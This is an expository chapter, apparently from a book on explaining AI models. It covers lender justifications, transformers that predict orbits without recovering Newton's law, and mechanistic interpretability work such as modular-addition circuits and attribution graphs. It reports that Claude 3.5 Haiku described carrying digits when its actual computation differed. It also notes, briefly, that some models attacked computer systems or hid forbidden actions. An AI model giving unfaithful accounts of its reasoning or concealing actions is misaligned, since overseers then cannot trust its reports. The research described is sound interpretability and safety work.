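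The comparison with judges has a weakness. A judge's published reasons carry legal weight, so an appeal court can overturn a judgment if they are bad, whatever the judge was really thinking. A lender's reasons have no such effect on its model. If a lender defends a refusal by citing missed payments, which its model never used, the model would still refuse the same application after the applicant proved that there were none. A justification helps the applicant only if it defends the factors that the model used.

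Górski wants both kinds of information in principle, but he favours leaving the model's exact workings in a black box and concentrating on the wider decision procedure. He suggests that AI language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such a system could easily write a persuasive defence of a decision that the credit model made on other grounds, so the requirement in CK's case to explain what was "actually applied" would still be necessary.

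### Secrets, costs and missing reasons

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Before the judgment in CK's case, European courts had generally accepted that people don't need enough information to recalculate their scores. Górski writes that companies could disclose the categories of data and the main factors while keeping the source code and exact parameters secret. American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrests, when the decision had a separate rationale.

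Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing a scoring formula than to justifying it. A lender can explain why it considers an old car a bad sign without revealing how many points it deducts for one. Its statistics on cars and defaults might be valuable to a competitor, but in the EU a court or authority can now examine claims of trade secrecy case by case.

Another objection is cost. When the CFPB cut back reporting on small business loans, it argued that unnecessary burdens raise the price of credit and may make it harder to get. Detailed explanations could do the same, depending on what lenders have to write. A lender whose model has 20 factors could write 20 justifications once and reuse them for every applicant. It would be much more expensive to have staff consider why a factor might not apply to a particular person, as Huang and Grote's proposal for case workers would require.

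The hardest problem is that a lender may not know why a factor predicts default. If the law strictly required lenders to justify every factor, that lender would have to drop the factor and perhaps lose accuracy, cite only the correlation, or make up a plausible explanation. The last is a real danger, as the false story about bacteria "eating" glucose showed. Regulation B at least gives lenders no reason to invent an explanation.

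A law could combine the two approaches by requiring lenders to name the factors they actually used and to give their evidence for each one, including any gaps in that evidence. A lender might write: "We counted the age of your car because our past borrowers with cars over ten years old defaulted twice as often as the others. We don't know why." An applicant who drives an old car because she has been saving for a house could show the lender her savings and reply that the pattern doesn't fit her.

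## A network that predicts orbits without recovering the law of gravity

Some lenders count the age of a car against applicants without knowing why. They have fitted a number to past loans and can say little more about it. Physicists also fit numbers to records, but many of their numbers have a meaning that others can check. Whether a fitted number means anything depends largely on where the formula containing it came from.

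### Two curves through the same four points

Suppose someone drops a ball and measures how far it has fallen at four moments. These invented measurements contain small errors:

| Time (seconds) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.78 | 3.13 |

According to physics, a falling ball speeds up at a constant rate g if air resistance is negligible, so distance = ½gt². Only g is left to fit, and the best value is 9.80 metres per second squared. A cubic polynomial has four adjustable numbers, enough to pass through all four points exactly:

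distance = 0.21 − 1.58t + 8.38t² − 2.29t³

The polynomial fits the measurements better, but it predicts that the ball has already fallen 21 centimetres before anyone lets go of it, and that it starts rising again after about 2.3 seconds. If the first measurement had been 0.20 instead of 0.21, g would still be 9.80, but the −1.58 would change to −1.37, and neither of those two numbers represents anything about the ball.

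The fitted g also applies to other experiments. For example, a one-metre pendulum should take 2π√(1/g), or 2.0 seconds, to swing there and back, so anyone with a string and a clock can check g. The weights of an ordinary neural network have even less meaning than the polynomial's coefficients, because rescaling can change the weights without changing any output.

A short formula can be meaningless too. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* recounts how the astronomer Johann Bode, following Johann Titius, fitted the planets' distances from the Sun using only their order. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ. Astronomers later found Uranus close to where the rule predicted. But the rule puts the next planet, Neptune, at 38.8, and its actual distance is 30. No accepted theory explained why the distances should follow this pattern, so nobody could tell in advance where it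 would fail.

### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found that T² = a³, where T is the planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the formula correctly predicts that its year lasts √(5.2³), or 11.9, Earth years.

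Kepler's laws describe the orbits without explaining them. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two masses attract each other with a force G·m₁·m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit around a star of mass M, this pull must equal the force that keeps the planet turning:

G·M·m / r² = m·4π²·r / T²,  so  T² = (4π² / GM)·r³

This is Kepler's rule again, but now we can see that its constant depends on the mass of the star. A planet at the Earth's distance from a star four times as heavy as the Sun would have a year half as long as the Earth's. Newton's law also gives g, which is G times the Earth's mass divided by the square of its radius. It also accounts for the slight departures from Kepler's ellipses that occur because the planets pull on one another. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using Newton's law to work out what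 was disturbing the orbit of Uranus.

Newton's law thus explains why Kepler's laws hold. It doesn't explain why masses attract at all, but it takes the explanation a step further, as the chemistry behind the tetracycline rule does.

### Predicting planets and then forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also recover Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the tiny pulls between planets. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones.

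The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, their average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

Kepler's laws could produce equally good predictions, so Vafa and colleagues tested the network on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They *fine-tuned* it for this by continuing its training on a small set of new examples. If it had already learned to work with Newton's quantities, a few examples should have been enough. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

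They then fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems and two observations from each of 1,000 test systems. To describe its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search program combined the two masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and favoured formulas that were accurate for their length. For five random samples of test points, it returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

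```
Newton's law   m₁·m₂ / r²

Sample 1       (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)
Sample 2       cos(cos(2.19·m₁))
Sample 3       cos(sin(0.48 / m₁))
Sample 4       sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
Sample 5       cos(cos(exp(m₂)))
```

Three of the five leave out the distance, so they imply that a planet would feel the same pull at any distance. The numbers 2.19 and 8569.2, like the polynomial's −1.58, have no physical meaning.

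The search program could find the right law. When Vafa and colleagues gave it forces predicted by a simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples. This comparison somewhat favours the simple method, which was given the true masses, whereas the network had to infer them from the planets' movements.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas support only a weaker conclusion. All five describe the same fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits well, small differences between samples can determine which poor fit ranks best. The network may have been doing the same complicated computation for every sample, one that none of the formulas captures.

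Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones. A second network, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, led to the formula m₁/eʳ, which, like gravity, gets weaker with distance. Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, also mostly failed to predict forces from a list of positions and ten examples. But their instructions did not identify the numbers as forces, and newer models are much more capable.

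### Why the network may not have needed forces

The simulation leaves out the pulls between planets, so every orbit is an exact ellipse and the network could predict positions without calculating a force. The traditional program that produced the training data apparently did the same, so a trace of it would not contain a force either. Vafa and colleagues write in an appendix that they obtained each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. But the people who wrote the program could derive that equation from Newton's law, and they knew they would need a different method to include the pulls between planets.

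Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a language. Their network therefore began training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. This inaccuracy makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

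They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use. With only the last two, it has to make a calculation like this:

next position ≈ 2·current − previous + acceleration·(time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. To do better, the network needs the acceleration, which depends on gravity. Liu and colleagues could read the force from this network's internal values with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When a network was given 100 earlier positions, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but they could read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. That network also predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

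The researchers' knowledge of physics contributed to this result. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need only two. All their stars also had the same mass. In a simulation with stars of different masses, like that of Vafa and colleagues, two positions would show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star is pulling.

### Whether fine-tuning damaged the evidence

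Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this test can destroy what researchers are trying to measure, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment, but also probed one layer of the trained network for the true forces without changing its weights, as researchers had done with chess concepts. On systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A similar probe of the raw positions reached only 0.45.

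Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the Sun. This could explain the inaccurate force predictions for our solar system. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues say the stars in those systems varied in mass.

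Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave a formula with a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. That is closer to Newton's law but not the same, since in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². The probe's average error was also about 25%. The two groups were partly asking different questions, since a network can contain information about forces, as the probe suggests, and still fail to use it when someone fine-tunes it for a new task.

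Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that their networks predicted badly and probes recovered almost nothing about the energy of the gas. After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71, because the network had learned the answer during the test. In a simpler gas simulation, a probe and symbolic regression gave the energy as 1.48 times the pressure. Theory gives 1.5 for that gas, so the number recovered from the network has a physical meaning in this case.

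Probes can also mislead. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained three networks on video of a frictionless pendulum and searched their internal values for a quantity that stays constant during each swing. The search did not use the pendulum's energy, but in each network it found a quantity that correlated with energy at about 0.97. The same search reached correlations of up to 0.91 in untrained networks.

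Bao therefore looked for better evidence than a correlation. Networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, contained no such constant quantity. When the frictionless networks predicted many steps ahead, the quantity began to drift, and correcting the drift reduced their errors by about 3%. Random corrections usually made the errors much worse, but in one of the three networks a few helped more than correcting the drift did. This is modest but direct evidence that the networks' predictions depended on something like energy.

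In the orbit experiment, the network predicted positions extremely well but adapted badly to a closely related task. It may still have contained some information about forces, and the experiments by Liu and Bao suggest that other networks can learn physical quantities under suitable conditions.

### Building in enough physics to find the rest

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity with the help of a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), three years before the orbit experiment. They used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculated a vector for each pair of bodies, added up the vectors acting on each body, and divided the total by a fitted number to get the body's acceleration.

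This design builds in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. The vectors therefore serve as forces and the fitted numbers as masses, much as the formula ½gt² gives g its meaning before anyone fits a value for it. The design also builds in Newton's third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally in opposite directions. It leaves the law of gravity for the network to learn.

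Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas against the forces the network had learned, and the best-scoring one had the form of Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that calculated forces with this formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error in the masses from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the original network. The meaning of a fitted mass is clear, but its value can still be wrong if the data contain little information about it. Some masses remained uncertain for this reason, mostly those of bodies that barely affect the others.

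Searching for a formula may not be enough. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, warn that one-step symbolic regression often produces long expressions with no physical meaning. Their method builds formulas in stages from meaningful parts, and it retraces the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a network that successfully models the orbit of Mars, but with the help of assumptions that arguably already contain some of Kepler's insight.

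Researchers have also used such methods on problems whose answers they did not already know. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas (2023)* describes a network that used experimental data to learn the forces between dust particles in an electrically charged gas. Its design included known symmetries and let the researchers estimate each particle's mass and charge. The relation between the two differed from the accepted theory, and although the researchers knew what the fitted numbers represented, they could not yet fully explain why.

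### Does understanding require a readable model?

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they don't understand. She thinks *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, limits them more than not understanding how the model works.

She begins with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin are on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how segregation could arise from fairly mild preferences, without racist institutions. To find out whether it did so in a real city, researchers need evidence about the people who live there. Studying how someone programmed the model would not help.

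Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but may partly rely on which tests doctors chose to order. A third predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers thought it supported a theory about hormones before birth, although it also picked up on grooming and photographic habits. Sullivan thinks the first network can provide the most understanding and the third the least, and opacity can't explain that difference.

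She makes an exception for models about which people know only the inputs and outputs. Her argument also relies on rough checks of which features a network uses, so it doesn't make methods for looking inside networks unnecessary.

Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling's model and treats machine-learning models as *phenomenological* models, which describe regularities without necessarily identifying their causes. Kepler's laws are a classic example. Schelling started with a possible cause, whereas a network starts with data. Sullivan acknowledges this difference in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to other critics. She also considers the worry that the outside evidence provides all the explanation and that the model is only a temporary tool. She answers that, even then, scientists would not need to know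 more about how the model works to understand its subject.

The orbit network is a difficult case for Sullivan's argument. There is excellent evidence that its predictions match the simulated planets, yet a student who asks why planets move in ellipses would learn nothing from them. Sullivan could answer that the evidence has to connect the relationships a model has learned with those in nature, which accurate predictions alone don't do. But then someone has to find out which relationships the network has learned, and that is hard because the network is opaque. Schelling's model is so simple that researchers knew which preference to look for in real cities. Doctors likewise saw from the readable pneumonia model that they should ask about asthma.

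Opacity therefore does not rule out understanding, but it can make the necessary evidence harder to collect. Sullivan is still right that reading a model is not enough. *From Observation to Insight (2026)* similarly warns that research on the inner workings of networks interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". If a probe finds an inverse-square force in a network, astronomers must check whether that force explains how real planets move.

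An astronomer before Newton could have learned a lot from the orbit network without examining its internals. She could have entered the first few positions of planets at various distances, timed the predicted orbits, and probably discovered that T² = a³, which her telescope would have confirmed. To get from there to Newton's law, she would have needed the idea that the force on a planet is the same one that pulls a ball to the ground, and the training data included no examples of falling balls.

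## Networks whose internal calculation has been worked out

Researchers disagree about to what extent networks that predict orbits calculate anything like a force. For a few smaller networks, they have worked out nearly the whole calculation in terms people understand. In this kind of work, called *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to replace a long trace of weighted sums with a shorter account whose intermediate steps mean something, as `ratio` does in the loan program.

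### A network that adds by turning dials

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`. The network has more than 200,000 weights and receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it starts with no information that 50 comes after 49.

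The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned more than a list of answers.

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a dial with 113 marks, a pointer that starts at 0 and moves 100 marks, then another 50, goes once round and stops at 37. The network uses five such dials. Each step of 1 moves the pointer by k marks, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the dial. The angle for a number a is w·a, where w = 2πk/113.

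For each dial, the first layer of the network supplies the sine and cosine of both angles. The middle layers then combine them, approximately, according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last step compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

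This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values from the five dials and chooses the c with the highest total. For 100 + 50, with all the dials weighted equally (the network's own weights differ somewhat), three of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
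| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first dial barely separates 45 from 37. They are eight steps apart, and eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn. On the second dial, they are almost opposite each other.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves. This did not show that the network used the waves, so they changed parts of the network and measured its *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. They replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3% with no effect on accuracy. When they instead removed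 the ten quantities that the last step uses (a sine and a cosine for each dial), the network did worse than random guessing.

The description in terms of dials lets a person follow the process by which the network reaches its output. The method can also be justified, because the identities it uses are theorems, and they explain why it works for pairs that were not in the training data. Nobody put that justification into the network, and the network carries out the method only approximately. Someone still has to check that the approximation is good enough, but here that takes just 12,769 runs.

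Recovering the method required a lot of manual work and the right mathematics. For multiplication modulo a prime, similar networks seemed to use a dense jumble of frequencies, and researchers suspected a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into the addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers had looked for waves over the numbers themselves, but the networks' internal values are as orderly as those of the addition network when analysed in terms of exponents. The earlier failure to find a readable method was therefore no evidence that the networks lacked one.

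### The same answers by a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that the networks did not all learn the same method. A standard transformer learned the method above, which the researchers call the *clock*. They simplified a second network by fixing its *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much information it takes from each position in the input. This network learned a method they call the *pizza*.

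The pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then finds the point midway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and all three midpoints are on the line from 2 to 8. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, whereas this one needs only absolute values, which ReLU units produce easily.

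The pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. In the formulas for the score of each candidate, this appears as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one circle can be close together on another. It got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

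The extra factor also made it possible to tell the methods apart. For each circle taken separately, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, or used a method that was neither clock nor pizza. Small changes in a network's design could abruptly change which method it used.

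*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are both versions of one more abstract procedure, related to a classical theorem about remainders. Both levels of description can be correct. The abstract one may be better for understanding how networks manage to add at all, but explaining why a particular network is unsure about a particular pair requires knowing about the midpoints. Because networks trained for the same job can use different versions, people need to check that an explanation still applies before reusing it for a new network.

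### Features and graphs in a language model

Nobody has found such a compact formula for a large language model. One obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly due to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units.

Two units, for example, can hold three concepts if each concept is an arrow in a plane and the arrows are 120° apart. When one concept is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two concepts are present together, each one measures only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Researchers call a combination of this kind a *feature* if it stands for something recognisable. (In feature attribution, the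 word just means an input.)

To find the features, they train a *sparse dictionary*. This is a second network that has to rebuild the values of the first from a very large stock of features while using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·(penalty for active features)

where y is the list of original values, ŷ is the reconstruction, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. If the dictionary rebuilds a layer's output from that layer's input, it is a *transcoder* and can stand in for the layer's calculation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. On average, about 235 of the features are active for each word or piece of a word. People name a feature by reading passages of text that activate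 it.

An *attribution graph* then shows how the active features led to one particular output. Each arrow in it has the value

(activity of the first feature) × (weight from the first feature to the second)

and the arrows into a feature add up to its activity, before a threshold that switches weak features off. The researchers delete the arrows and features that contribute least and group similar features together. The result resembles a dynamic slice, which also covers a single run of a program. But a slice consists of the program's own instructions, whereas an attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. The researchers therefore have to test what they find on the original.

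### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the model works out 36 + 59. Its graph has two main paths:

```
rough size    about 36 + about 60     →  the sum is near 92
last digit    ends in 6 + ends in 9   →  the sum ends in 5
both paths together                   →  95
```

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Carrying is a sound method that gives 95, so the reply justifies the answer. But the graph contains no such step, even when the researchers traced the 95 from that same conversation. Like the loan officer who cited missed payments, the model gave a respectable reason that was not faithful to the process. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating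 explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by changing features inside the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the answer changed to 98. Its rough size stayed the same, but its last digit became that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. So the graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

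The model also uses the last-digit feature when nobody has asked for a sum. In one text, it has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number. The feature for "ends in 6 + ends in 9" is active and helps produce 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for "ends in 9 + ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

Another graph is similar to the explanations MYCIN gave. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check. It answered visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure, and they led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed these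 features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

A physician who typed WHY to MYCIN would also have learned which possible diagnosis a question was meant to test. Neither answer gives the medical reason the disease causes the symptom. Unlike MYCIN's complete trace, this graph shows only part of what the model did. In a similar case about chest pain, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two diagnoses against each other.

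### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they show only a small fraction of what the model did.

Part of the problem is that the substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues built one for a smaller model and found that it chose the same next word or word piece as the model in only 50% of test cases, which excluded those where the model gave its top choice a very high probability. To study a single prompt, they add *error nodes*, which correct the substitute's values to match the original's but which nobody can interpret. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace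 the refusal back to those words.

The graphs also take the model's attention as given. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the right answer was "(B) 1945". The graph traced the model's answer back to the letter B beside that year but didn't show the key step, how the model had picked out 1945.

A graph can match the model's output and still be wrong about the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the type of transcoder that Anthropic used on a toy network whose true calculation was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty for active features, which keeps the graphs short enough to read, can encourage this because a shortcut may need fewer features. The tests on the original model offer some protection. For example, the model completes a sentence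 about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if the state played no part in the answer.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects networks to become harder to explain as they grow. People can take in only so much information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave more out. That is probably right in general, but how much is left out also depends on what the network has learned. Five frequencies and a few identities account for nearly everything that the addition network's 200,000 weights do, and making the network larger would not make addition more complicated. A language model handles far more varied material, and Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple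 answers their most consistent finding.

### Whether hidden units can stand for anything

The AI researcher Walid Saba argues in Communications of the ACM that this effort has to fail. He says an explanation retraces the steps that led to a decision, which is possible only if each step can be undone to recover its parts. If a hidden unit with two inputs outputs 0.87, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced that number, so the parts can't be recovered from it. Saba concludes that no unit or group of units has a recoverable meaning, and that no explanation can ever be obtained from a neural network.

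The argument would also rule out explaining the loan program's output. The program's ratio of 0.45 could come from a debt of 1,350 and an income of 3,000, or from 450 and 1,000, so that division can't be undone either. Nobody needs to undo it, because the program's trace records which numbers went in, and so does a network's trace.

A network's trace lacks names for its intermediate values, but the addition network shows that people can sometimes supply them. Groups of its hidden units calculate cos(w(a + b)), which is the position of a pointer on a dial. Most single units also follow one frequency closely. Saba accepts that a group of units can represent something like a cat's whiskers, but he thinks the meaning disappears when the network next combines values. In the addition network, however, the next step uses the pointer's position to select the answer.

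McDermott's pessimism is more accurate for large language models, as a description of what people can do now. Some of his suspicion is also warranted for the names that researchers give to features. Someone chose the label "ends in 6" after looking at examples, and the answer of 91 suggests that it may be too neat. But researchers can test a label by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. An argument that features can't mean anything doesn't explain why these tests often succeed.

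### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Passing a test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are different ways to calculate it, including these two:

```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
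(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

A program's code shows which method it uses to calculate a result. Méloux and colleagues studied a network that calculates XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to try every possible way of matching a method's intermediate values to groups of units. For each match, they replaced an intermediate value with the one it would have had for a different input, and checked whether the network's output changed as it would under that method. Two different methods passed this strict test perfectly, each at several places in the network. The researchers also looked for parts of the network that could calculate XOR on their own, and found many, each with several valid interpretations.

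XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has few chances to fail, and this result doesn't show how many rival explanations would survive for the addition network. But it does mean that Nanda and colleagues' thorough tests support the dials without excluding every alternative. Zhong and colleagues' work suggests a remedy, which is to look for a measurement that would come out differently under a second explanation. They could do this because they had already thought of a second explanation, the pizza.

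Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that an explanation is unique. One could require only that an explanation lets people predict or control what the network does. That may be enough for someone repairing a model. It is less satisfactory for a person who asks which factors decided their case, because two explanations that predict the same outputs could give different intermediate reasons.

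Two leading research groups have since moved towards more practical aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model behaved badly, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

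Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update therefore doesn't rule out full explanations, but it suggests that the team sees more value, for now, in narrower questions, such as what a model was representing internally when it took a particular action. One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts at a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably. A list of such concepts doesn't fully explain the calculation, but it may be enough for investigators.

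### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Scientists also have reason to look inside networks because a network may have found something in the data that they missed. AlphaZero's ideas helped grandmasters solve chess puzzles even though nobody could name the ideas, but medical researchers need an idea they can state and test. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies transcoders to ESM2, a network trained on protein sequences, and recovers 82–89% of ESM2's performance. This is progress in understanding ESM2, but it does not necessarily teach scientists anything about proteins.

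In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability firm Goodfire describes how it and the biotechnology firm Prima Mente studied Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA data. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

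The researchers expected the network to rely on *methylation*, chemical marks on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that it represented both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments. To find out which it used, they trained a sparse dictionary and calculated which features contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the network's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

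This gave them a hypothesis that they could test without Pleiades. They fitted a logistic regression to 11 measurements of fragment length and tried it on 25 people from a separate study. They did the same with the kinds of measurement that earlier research had used. The results below are AUCs, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
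| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the advantage of fragment length could still be partly luck. Encouragingly, the pattern held up in the second group, whose members differed in age and had been diagnosed by a different method. The combined model scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain damage in general.

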